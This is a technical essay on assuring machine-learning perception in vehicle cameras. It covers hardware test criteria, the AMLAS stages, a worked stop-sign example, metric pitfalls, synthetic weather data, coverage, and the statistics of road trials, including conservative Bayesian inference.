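Bloomfield and colleagues are right that these methods are mature. A supplier can buy the tests from many laboratories, and an assessor will know how to read the reports. The pass criteria are a bigger problem, because most predate cameras that send images to a trained model.

Basler's cameras passed their vibration tests because they showed no detectable damage and "produced normal images" afterwards. FLIR's *Testing Criteria and Thresholds* (2018) sets the criterion that a camera be "functionally operational" between −30 and 80 °C. After its durability tests, the US rear-view standard checks only the field of view and the size at which objects appear. That check is reasonable for a driver, who can recognise a child in a slightly blurred or noisy picture, but for a model, passing it shows little more than that the camera still produces images.

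Many faults degrade a camera's pictures without stopping them. For example, Possenti and colleagues list heat that evaporates lubricants and impairs the focus, which leaves the camera sending blurred pictures. The way engineers run a test can also hide a problem. ISO calls for functional tests to be as short as possible so that the device doesn't heat itself up and make the test temperature inaccurate. But a pedestrian-detection camera does heat itself up on a long drive, so a short test may understate the noise in its pictures.

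The FMEA has a similar difficulty, because analysts need to know what the model can tolerate to decide whether a fault is dangerous. Suppose 30 of the 200 failures they classed as harmless make the picture slightly noisier, and the noise causes the model to miss pedestrians. If no diagnostic detects the noise, the undetected dangerous rate rises from 3 to 33 FIT, and the single-point fault metric falls from 99.4% to 93.4%. The camera would then meet the targets for ASIL B but not for C or D, even though its hardware has not changed.

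Regulators have started to deal with a related gap in interference tests. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted an amendment to UN Regulation 10, which covers electromagnetic compatibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 3 to the 07 series of amendments* (2026), it adds a test with the automated driving system active, with its own failure criteria. Such a test is hard to arrange because a test chamber contains no traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Conducting the ADS Active Test Specified in Annex 6* suggests simulating the sensors' input or, if the system won't start in the chamber, testing it while inactive and watching its warning indicators and diagnostics. The second option could miss interference that degrades the image without triggering a warning.

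ISO 16750 already lets the customer and supplier agree on which functions to check. For the pedestrian camera, they could replace the check "produces normal images" with a heat test in which the camera runs the model at full load for two hours at 85 °C. The laboratory would then measure noise, sharpness, image timing and any shift in the camera's angle, and compare each with the limit in the interface contract. It should also save the images so that the ML team can check whether the model still recognises people in them.

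The test report should give the measured values as well as the verdict. If the supplier later retrains the model and the new version tolerates less noise, the laboratory has to repeat the test if the report gives only a pass. If the report gives the noise level at 85 °C, the engineers can compare it with the new limit in a few minutes, provided the new model doesn't make the camera run hotter.

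## Assuring the ML part from its data, training and verification

Engineers have a theory that predicts heat damage but none that predicts what a trained model will miss. The argument for the ML part therefore also has to cover how the developers made the model and who checked it.

The development argument in the Adelard template has four claims. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the claim about the platform and tools to a separate sub-case and say more about the other three:

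- The algorithm suits the task. Published papers and operating experience can support the general type of network, but the developers also have to justify their own version of it, such as its layers.
- The data are adequate. Developers usually start from a general collection of images. They have to show that it is large, varied and correctly labelled, and that they have adapted it properly to their application.
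- The training process is sound. Somebody defined a suitable process, competent people followed it, and it produced the right results.

A team can do well on all four claims and still produce a model that misses too many people, so the argument also needs verification and relies mostly on it. Verification depends on the data too, because a test on the wrong images shows very little.

### The six stages of AMLAS

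In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues criticise the Adelard template and similar work for not explaining how to link development activities to the structure of the safety case. Their method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), comes from the University of York and has six stages, each with a GSN pattern that engineers fill in with their own documents. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK.

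1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the component, the vehicle and the surroundings, and record the safety requirements allocated to the component. These requirements don't mention ML. This stage supplies the top claim, that the component meets the requirements in the defined environment, and the explicit assumption that the requirements are right.
2. **Requirements.** Engineers translate the safety requirements into ML metrics, for both normal performance and robustness to changed conditions. They check the translation by expert review, or by simulating a vehicle whose component meets the ML requirements. This links the test scores to safety.
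3. **Data.** Engineers set requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. They then create separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and argue that the data meet the requirements.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, log the reasons for their decisions, and select a model using the internal test data. The log supports the claim that they chose a suitable model and trained it properly.
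5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers haven't used. These data should contain many difficult but realistic cases. Formal proofs can add further evidence where they are feasible.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the vehicle's hardware and software match what the developers assumed, repeat the tests there, and plan how to monitor the model in service. This extends the argument from the trained model to the installed one.

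Findings at a later stage can require engineers to revisit an earlier one. Deployment of one AMLAS-assured tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed. The tool could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The engineers had to re-evaluate the hazard analysis.

### Stop signs in 95% of frames

Hawkins works through most of these steps in the January 2025 example for BSI, the British standards body. A car's camera has to detect stop signs. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and engineers convert this into requirements on the model using the number of signs the car will meet, the frame rate and the braking distance. The example gives the resulting requirements but not the calculation:

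- The model detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign where there is none in fewer than 1% of frames. (This is the clearer wording of Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example.)
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames a second. The first requirement allows the model to miss eight or nine of them. The limit on false detections would allow 18 a minute, so the software after the model has to wait for several matching detections before the car brakes. The first requirement is also ambiguous, because if engineers pool the frames from all signs, a model could pass while missing one sign in 20 completely.

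Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one. The mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90, and must stay there across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Five data requirements follow:

| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and the resolution is identical |
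| All signs are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany; staff remove the irrelevant signs |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained staff draw the boxes and others check random samples |
| Each UK sign has the same number of samples | Developers merge rare wildlife signs into one class and use fewer speed signs |
| Every viable combination of the listed conditions appears | Developers add synthetic images, because the data contain too little heavy rain |

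The data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, and the developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. They start from a network that an autonomous truck used, which saves training time, and train many candidates. From those that meet the requirements, they choose one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

A separate team then creates the verification data, including hard combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps its average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hawkins assumes throughout that other parts of the safety case deal with hardware and platform faults.

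### What an average precision of 0.90 guarantees

The translation into average precision is a weak step. Let p(r) be the precision at recall r, and R the highest recall the model reaches at any confidence threshold. Precision can't exceed 1, and counts as 0 beyond R, so

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr \le R$$

An average precision of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the model can reach a recall of 0.90. A model that finds the sign in 90% of frames and reports no false detections meets the ML requirement, but it misses the sign in twice as many frames as the safety requirement allows.

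Raising the limit to 0.95 would not solve this, because the model might reach that recall only at a confidence threshold so low that the car would brake for advertising boards. At the threshold the car uses, recall could be much lower. Restricting the requirement to stop signs does help, because a model could have an average recall of 0.977 over all 43 classes without ever finding a stop sign.

Position is harder still to assure. Under average precision, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is high enough, but IoU measures overlap in the image, not metres on the road. Hawkins suggests showing that a box whose IoU is too low also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case needs to show the converse, that every box that breaks the limit also has too low an IoU, because otherwise a badly placed sign can still count as correct.

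For example, suppose the car judges distance from the size of the box. A box 41% too large in both directions, which passes at an IoU threshold of 0.5, would make a sign 80 metres away appear 57 metres away, an error of 23 metres. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. A car with a map or a radar could judge the distance more accurately, but the model alone would then no longer meet the requirement.

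A simple remedy is to measure misses, false detections and position errors separately, at the threshold the car will use. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

### German images as evidence for UK roads

Removing German signs from the data still leaves some UK signs with no pictures, so the data set cannot meet the requirement to contain equal numbers of every UK sign. Merging the wildlife signs also conflicts with this requirement, because each sign still has few samples. The German images are more useful for stop signs alone, since both countries use a red octagon marked "STOP". But British cars drive on the left, so the signs usually stand on the other side of the picture, against different backgrounds.

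Hawkins doesn't name the data set, but its size matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer*. The benchmark has 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from about 10 hours of daytime video recorded in March, October and November 2010. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the benchmark, presents it as a classification problem, with one sign in each image and a narrow border around the sign.

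If the example uses these images, they can't support most of its claims. Testing a model on cropped signs doesn't show that it can find a small sign in a whole street scene. Every image contains a sign, so the images can't be used to measure how often the model reports a stop sign on a road with no signs. None of the images were taken at night, although the requirements include darkness.

The number of images is also misleading because the benchmark has 30 pictures of each physical sign, taken as the car approached. It therefore covers only 1,728 signs, or about 40 per class. If developers set aside 20% of the pictures at random for testing, nearly every test picture would show a sign that also appears in the development data, and the model could score well by memorizing those signs. Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by keeping all pictures of one sign in the same set, and anyone who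 reuses the data has to do the same.

A supplier could still use German images for early training, but the verification data would have to be full scenes from British roads, preferably taken with the production camera.

### How much a haze test shows

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe the tool behind the haze result in *DeepCert*. It blends each pixel x with a fog colour C:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

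At a haze level ε of 0 the picture is unchanged, and at 1 it is a single solid colour. For each picture, the tool repeatedly halves a range of haze levels to find the point where the model's answer becomes wrong. In the road-sign experiment, the models had to identify which of seven speed-limit signs appeared in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Two models labelled even a solid-colour picture as one particular speed limit, so they appeared almost immune to haze on that sign.

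Passing a test at a haze level of 0.5 doesn't show that a model works at every lower level, but formal verification can prove that it does for a given picture. The DeepCert team used formal verification on 30 pictures with two small models, and in all 30 cases the proof and the test gave the same limit. However, the models were only about 82% and 85% accurate on clear pictures, and Paterson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such proofs don't yet scale to many networks that industry uses.

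The speed-sign experiments measured how often models named a sign correctly, whereas the stop-sign plot shows average precision for a detector. Paterson and colleagues call the plot "illustrative", so it is best to treat the value of 0.5 as a placeholder for a real measurement. Hawkins also wants the model to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, and checking this would require a test with human drivers.

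Even a real measurement would need careful interpretation, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains. The equivalent haze level for an object at distance d is therefore

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the level is 0.91. If a model works only up to 0.5, its test results would not show that it can find the sign at the required distance in dense fog.

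### Synthetic rain, fog and darkness

Developers use synthetic weather because real fog is rare and nobody can order it for a test day. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether results carry over. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared each model's score on artificially altered pictures with its score on real pictures taken in bad conditions. Across models, the correlation between the two scores was:

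| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 alterations | All conditions together | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic alterations are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. That may be enough for choosing between models, but a safety case needs more. A high correlation means that models that do better than others in synthetic snow also tend to do better in real snow, but all of them could still miss twice as many signs in real snow as in synthetic snow.

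Even when synthetic images of bad weather look realistic, a model may fail at a different rate on them than on real ones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until two measures of appearance fall within the usual range for real weather. This check doesn't compare models' failure rates on synthetic and real images.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats scenes from simulators and generative models as objective evidence that a system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. This seems too strong unless somebody has compared the results with those from real scenes. If a model fails in synthetic fog, the developers have a good reason to investigate, but a pass in any synthetic condition should count as evidence only where the same model and camera have shown similar miss rates in real and synthetic versions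 of that condition.

The stop-sign example adds synthetic images to both the development data and the verification data. If the same software generates both, the model may learn to handle the rain in that software's images and still fail in real rain. The verification team should at least use a different generator.

### Doubts about the data and the training

Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for the development argument with possible mitigations. The last column below gives an assessment of each.

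| Doubt | Proposed mitigation | How far it answers the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is unsuitable | Early review, published results and experience | Well for a widely used detector, less well for the developers' own changes |
| Tiny changes in a picture change the output | Tests with added noise; several models working together | Partly, because the models may make the same mistakes |
| There are too few data | Early calculation of how much data the safety target needs | Well for common conditions, poorly for rare ones |
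| The data are not varied enough | Additional altered images | Only for variations that developers can imitate realistically |
| Nobody has checked the data | Extra checks and guidance for labelling | Mostly, though people may disagree about partly hidden signs |
| The data don't represent the real world | Justification of how developers collected them; comparison of feature distributions | Only for the features that somebody compares |
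| The developers overtrained the model, so it has memorised examples | Tests designed to reveal this | Well if the test pictures are truly separate |
| Conditions change over time | Regular reviews and continuous data collection | Partly, because cars may meet a change before the developers do |
| The metrics don't measure safety | A justified link from each metric to the hazard analysis | Fully if the link is valid, which average precision fails to achieve for stop signs |

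The mitigations work best for mistakes that a reviewer can find in the records, such as poor labels or overlapping data sets. They are much weaker against features that nobody thought to record. If every stop sign in the training data stands beside a junction, the model may rely on the junction, and comparing weather and lighting would not reveal this. Bloomfield and colleagues list the doubt that irrelevant features may dominate the algorithm. One way to investigate it is to move or remove the background and see whether the output changes.

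They also name deliberately poisoned data as a concern, but list no mitigation for it in their summary table. They recommend more variety among models that work together, but warn that this might add complexity for little benefit.

### Covering combinations of conditions

The stop-sign example requires data on every viable combination of its six listed conditions. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. With about 40 physical stop signs in the data, almost all combinations would have no examples.

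Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. It uses a covering array, which *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes as a small set of tests that includes every combination of any two conditions, or any three in a stricter version. For the stop signs, about 20 well-chosen combinations would cover every pair, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign. They might not include a half-hidden sign in fog and darkness, which involves three conditions, so Hawkins's approach of asking experts for especially difficult combinations remains useful.

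Arif and colleagues go further and predict results for larger combinations of conditions. They train a second model on test results for one and two conditions, and use it to predict results for three and four. Conditions often interact, so engineers can't reliably multiply the accuracies for each one. If conditions were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time with blur, 80% with low contrast and 70% with a change of scale would be right 50.4% of the time with all three. On five classification tasks, four of them with images, the method's overall error was below 7%, and it saved 60–80% of the model runs.

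This is a good way to find combinations that deserve a real test. It can't replace that test for the stop signs, because the requirement allows misses in only 5% of frames, and a prediction error of several percent could hide a violation.

A claim of "pairwise coverage" also depends on how engineers define the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point for models that answer questions about pictures. In the stop-sign example, engineers could treat rain and fog as two conditions, or define one "weather" condition with 16 combinations of rain and fog. With the single weather condition, covering every pair of weather and glare values would cover all combinations of rain, fog and glare. The safety case therefore has to list the conditions along with the coverage. *M$^3$-Test* also recommends judging a test set by the failures it exposes rather than by coverage alone.

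*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies EASA's objectives for data to simulated near-collisions between aircraft. The method first checks whether the data reflect how conditions are distributed in the ODD, then whether the combinations of conditions are complete. The order also matters, because filling a gap in the distribution adds data and changes the mix of combinations, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check.

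The camera's own condition adds many more combinations. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts causes of camera degradation into five groups, such as manufacturing variation and wear. Removing impossible combinations leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the groups, or 252 in total. Combining situations across groups would give about 80 million. The paper recommends attaching a defined set of conditions to each performance requirement, for example requiring the model to find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away in all the situations listed. It leaves deciding which situations to test first to future work.

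### Combining different kinds of evidence

A single pass rate can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a model finds the sign in 980 of 1,000 daytime encounters and 8 of 8 at night. The pooled pass rate is 98%, but eight encounters are hardly any evidence of how the model performs at night.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations and keep a separate record for each. They use Subjective Logic, a form of probability calculation that separates belief from uncertainty. With r successes, s failures and a constant W, which is often 2 when there are two possible outcomes,

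$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W} \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

Here b is the belief that the model will succeed, and u is the uncertainty left by the lack of evidence. For daytime, b is 0.978 and u is 0.002, while for night-time, b is 0.8 and u is 0.2. The higher u for night-time shows where data are missing. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector for people and other road users, and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate concealed.

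Developers weight the verification result for each situation by how often that situation occurs in driving, because they deliberately include more hard cases than drivers normally meet. Suppose a model finds 97% of signs in clear weather and 80% in fog. If 30% of the verification images show fog, the overall result is 92%. If fog makes up 2% of driving, the result on the road would be nearly 97%. The safety case should report both the weighted average and the result for fog, because a car that meets its target on average may still be unsafe in fog.

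The record for each situation can combine design analysis, field data and expert judgement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends this approach to updating confidence in a safety argument while the system is in service. How well such combinations work depends on whether the sources are independent. In an example from *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), uncertainty falls as independent sources agree.

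Evidence from development is often less independent than it looks. In the stop-sign example, different people may prepare the internal test and verification data, but if both sets come from the same 10 hours of German video, they have the same gaps. Combining their results would reduce the calculated uncertainty about performance on British roads, even though neither set contains images of those roads.

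## Assuring the ML part from trials and operating experience

Trials expose the camera to people and places that its developers didn't select, so they can reveal gaps in the training data. The verification images can't reveal those gaps because they come from the same German drives as the training images. Trials also test the production lens, the installed model and the post-processing together over whole encounters.

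### Four kinds of trial

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four set-ups. The more a set-up resembles real driving, the less control engineers have over it.

| Trial | What it can show about the pedestrian camera | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation, with simulated scenes and a simulated camera | Performance in thousands of chosen encounters, including collisions, early and at low cost | Whether the model does equally well on real images; the simulated camera may not match the real one's resolution or speed |
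| Target hardware with simulated scenes | Whether the installed model gives correct and timely output on its own processor | How the model copes with real light, dirt and movement |
| Test track | How the complete camera responds to dummies that step out on cue | How often it misses the many kinds of people that nobody staged |
| Open road | How often it misses people in ordinary traffic | Performance in encounters that are too rare or dangerous to wait for |

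In a simulation, engineers can have a pedestrian step into the road in the same way a thousand times and change only the pedestrian's coat. On the open road, they may never see the same encounter twice, and a missed detection can lead to an injury unless a safety driver intervenes. It is also harder to find out why the camera missed someone on the road than in a simulation, which can log every intermediate step.

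Engineers can check a simulation by staging some of its encounters on a track and comparing the results. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a small check like this, with two real drives towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. At 10 mph, the detector was confident at first and then lost the sign. At 25 mph, it failed to detect the sign systematically. Simulated drives had shown similar patterns. Two drives can confirm that a simulated weakness is real, but they can't show how often it occurs.

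Track trials have a similar limitation because engineers choose the staged encounters for their difficulty. The share of encounters missed on the track therefore differs from the share missed on the road. Only open-road trials include each kind of encounter about as often as it occurs in use, so the simplest statistical argument starts with them.

### How many encounters a claim needs

Let p be the probability that the camera misses a pedestrian in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below p, engineers need enough encounters to bring this chance down to 5%:

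$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This is the formula for testing sample cameras again, with encounters in place of cameras. Similar calculations give the numbers needed when the trial includes one or two misses:

| Claimed limit on the miss probability | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 | 31,500 |
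| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

If a trial car meets a pedestrian stepping into its path once every 10 hours, fifty cars driving 8 hours a day would need about a year to collect 15,000 encounters. They would need about 205 years to collect enough for the limit of one in a million.

"95% confidence" here means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a failure-free run, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

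Good models can also fail this test. A model whose true miss probability is 1 in 2,000, half the limit in the table's first row, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. Even a model ten times better than the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. A supplier therefore needs either a model far better than its claim or a test plan that allows some misses.

The team has to fix the plan before the trial starts. Suppose it plans to stop after 2,995 encounters, sees one miss, and decides to continue to 4,742, the number required when one miss is allowed. A model whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would pass under one rule or the other 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%.

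A miss may also have a cause engineers can remove, such as too few training pictures of people in reflective coats. Retraining might help, but it creates a new model, and the old model's encounters don't automatically count as evidence for the new one.

### Why frames don't count as encounters

At 30 frames a second, 100 seconds of video contains 3,000 frames. If frames counted as independent demands, a supplier could claim a miss probability below 1 in 1,000 after those 100 seconds without a miss.

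If a model misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If it instead always misses the 5% of pedestrians who are badly lit, that chance is 1 in 20.

Real misses do come in long runs. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a real vehicle directly ahead that a detector failed to match for about 16 seconds, or about 160 annotated frames. Even if the detector missed the vehicle in half of all frames, independent errors would practically never produce such a run. One reason, given in *TRIM* (2026), is that perception failures often develop gradually as something blocks the view or a sensor degrades. Misses in successive frames then share the same cause.

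The timing of missed detections can matter more than their number. *GateTrace* (2026) tested software that counts people crossing a line in a crowd by deleting half of its observations. The software still found about 90% of the crossings when the deletions were scattered in time, but about 22% when they came in continuous blocks. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) likewise found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did.

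Short gaps in detection can cause a crash. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of motorway runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had reappeared before these crashes, but the controller treated it as a new object and braked late.

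Post-processing can bridge some gaps in detection by predicting where a person has moved, but current methods don't bridge long gaps reliably. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave seven trackers the same pedestrian detections from a mobile robot's laser scanner. After one second without detections, the best tracker still had the right person in roughly the right place in 45.4% of cases, the second best in 37.0%, and the others in under 1%. With the true identities and movements supplied, one tracker reached 86.8%. On a road, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. The tracking figures may differ there, because the robot worked in crowds on a university campus.

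Engineers therefore have to define what counts as a failed encounter. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after 9 consecutive missed frames, and 5 more misses lead to a crash, so a failed encounter is a run of 14 missed frames. Burton's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) similarly states a pedestrian requirement over "any sequence of N images".

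Engineers can still use single-frame results if they can link them to sequences. Salay and colleagues do this with a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a harmful sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. Each condition gets its own formula, because errors that occur separately in clear weather may occur together in rain. Engineers have to measure how strongly the errors are correlated, which again requires recordings of whole encounters.

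Encounters aren't perfectly independent either, since those on one drive share the weather, the light and often the street. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If each drive has m encounters whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n encounters are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 encounters per drive and a correlation of only 0.05, 3,000 encounters are worth about 500. Thirty long drives are therefore much weaker evidence than 3,000 encounters spread over hundreds of days and places.

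### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the 3/p rule, Bayesian inference can take into account what engineers learned during development. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible miss rates, and updates it with the trial results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when a trial has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor chose for convenience.

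Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only a partial prior. Zhao and colleagues need two statements about the unknown miss probability X:

- With probability θ, X is no higher than an engineering target ε, which is stricter than the claimed limit p.
- X can't be lower than some floor, because no real system is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. Zhao and colleagues prove which of them gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the trial, and use that one. When the trial has no failures, this least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the claimed limit. The good model is then as poor as the assessor's belief allows, and the bad one is only barely bad. These two are the hardest to tell apart by testing. The confidence that X is no higher than p is at least

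$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues count miles, but the same formula works for encounters. Suppose the supplier wants to claim that the camera misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Its developers aimed for 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. After 830 encounters without a miss, the result is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.9999^{830}}{0.9\times0.9999^{830}+0.1\times0.999^{830}}\approx0.95$$

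The ordinary calculation needs about 3,000 encounters. The saving depends on the prior belief:

| Belief that the model meets the target | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The conservative method needs more encounters than the ordinary one if the assessor starts with less than about 56% confidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal crashes. The ordinary method needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that automated cars are as safe as American drivers were in 2013. The conservative method needs 69 million if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars meet a target 100 times stricter, and 476 million if the assessor starts with 10% confidence.

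Engineers can't use this prior to support a limit stricter than the target, however many encounters the camera completes without a miss, because the assessor never stated any belief about a stricter limit.

#### After one miss

If the camera misses a pedestrian in encounter 831, and the assessor had set the floor at one miss in a million, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 2%. To return to 95%, the camera needs about 7,660 encounters in total with no further miss, compared with 4,742 in the ordinary calculation.

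The fall is so steep because the least favourable prior has changed. It now puts the 90% belief at the floor, where a miss would be extremely unlikely, so a single miss is strong evidence that the model isn't good. If the assessor could justify a higher floor of one in 100,000, about 5,400 encounters would be enough. Evidence that similar models always have some misses is useful because it can help justify a higher floor.

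### Justifying the prior belief

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief that a system meets its targets on the fraction of earlier systems, developed and verified in a similar way, that turned out to meet theirs after long use. The assessor should then lower this figure to allow for doubts about the records. Simulation without failures can raise the figure.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) include independent tests, robustness analyses and the quality of the development process as further evidence. They recommend using formal methods, which analysts have used for nuclear risk, to turn expert judgement into probabilities. These methods make the judgement easier to check but don't produce a single correct number. If probabilities of 60% and 90% are both defensible, the safety case should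 show the result for each.

A 90% belief looks hard to justify for the pedestrian model today. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this figure could come from relatively simple backup systems without ML, which engineers can verify by established methods. The ML part of the camera has no such backup. Its developers have test scores, but few will have earlier models whose miss rates they know from years of use. If the belief they can justify is nearer 50%, the conservative method won't shorten the trials, but it still makes the assessor state the belief openly.

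In the Adelard template, a side claim has to justify combining development evidence with trials. For the camera, it could read: "The prior belief is based only on evidence from outside the trials. The trials sample encounters as they occur in the ODD and use the production camera and model. The encounters are close to independent, and every miss can be found in the records." If engineers raise their prior belief because of a road trial and then count the same trial in the formula, the first condition fails and the result is too optimistic.

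If there is even a small doubt that trial results are independent, further successes can eventually reduce the guaranteed confidence. In Salako and Muhammad's model, which allows for such a doubt by letting each result depend on the previous one, this confidence at first rose with each success and later fell towards zero. A very long failure-free run can come from a good system, but also from a long stretch of easy conditions, such as a dry summer.

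In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) similarly call operational testing "futile" if the assessor's confidence is too low at the start, because favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence. To avoid this, the team needs separate evidence that its trials covered varied conditions, rather than simply more miles on the same roads.

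### Results for each situation

Trials in varied conditions also need separate results for each condition. For *CUBICS*, Herd and colleagues used a fairly recent detector, YOLOv12-Large, which they trained on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. They tested it on the collection's 10,000 validation images, sorted by weather and time of day. For people, the results included:

| Conditions | People in the images | Found | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
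|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The expected recall is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. Overall expected recall was 78% for cars, 66% for trucks and 57% for bicycles.

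The Adelard template's 2021 figure of 87% for YOLOv3 on traffic lights is now out of date. The newer scores don't show a decline, because the two tests used different objects and images, and the newer one includes people who are far away or mostly hidden.

Neither set of scores measures how reliable perception is in service. The 65.3% is a benchmark rate per person per image, not per encounter.

The detector almost certainly has a real weakness in fog at dawn or dusk, although its exact size is unclear. If the 22 detections were independent, 5 successes would give a 95% range of about 8% to 45% for the true recall, well below the overall figure. Herd and colleagues instead treat the foggy result mainly as a lack of data, and suggest restricting use in such conditions or testing more.

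When Herd and colleagues combined the results for all situations, weighting each by how often it occurred, they got the same expected recall as the pooled calculation, 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The pooled calculation treats the 24,650 results as if they came from one unchanging situation, while the combined one accounts for uncertainty about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

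The method depends on knowing the conditions in which each result was recorded. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic, and the small sample made this worse. When conditions in service are uncertain, they split each result between the possible conditions. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

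They also acknowledge that misses may cluster within a category, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Adding clothing as a category would help, but more categories mean less data in each. Old results also keep their full weight, so a decline in performance could take a long time to show.

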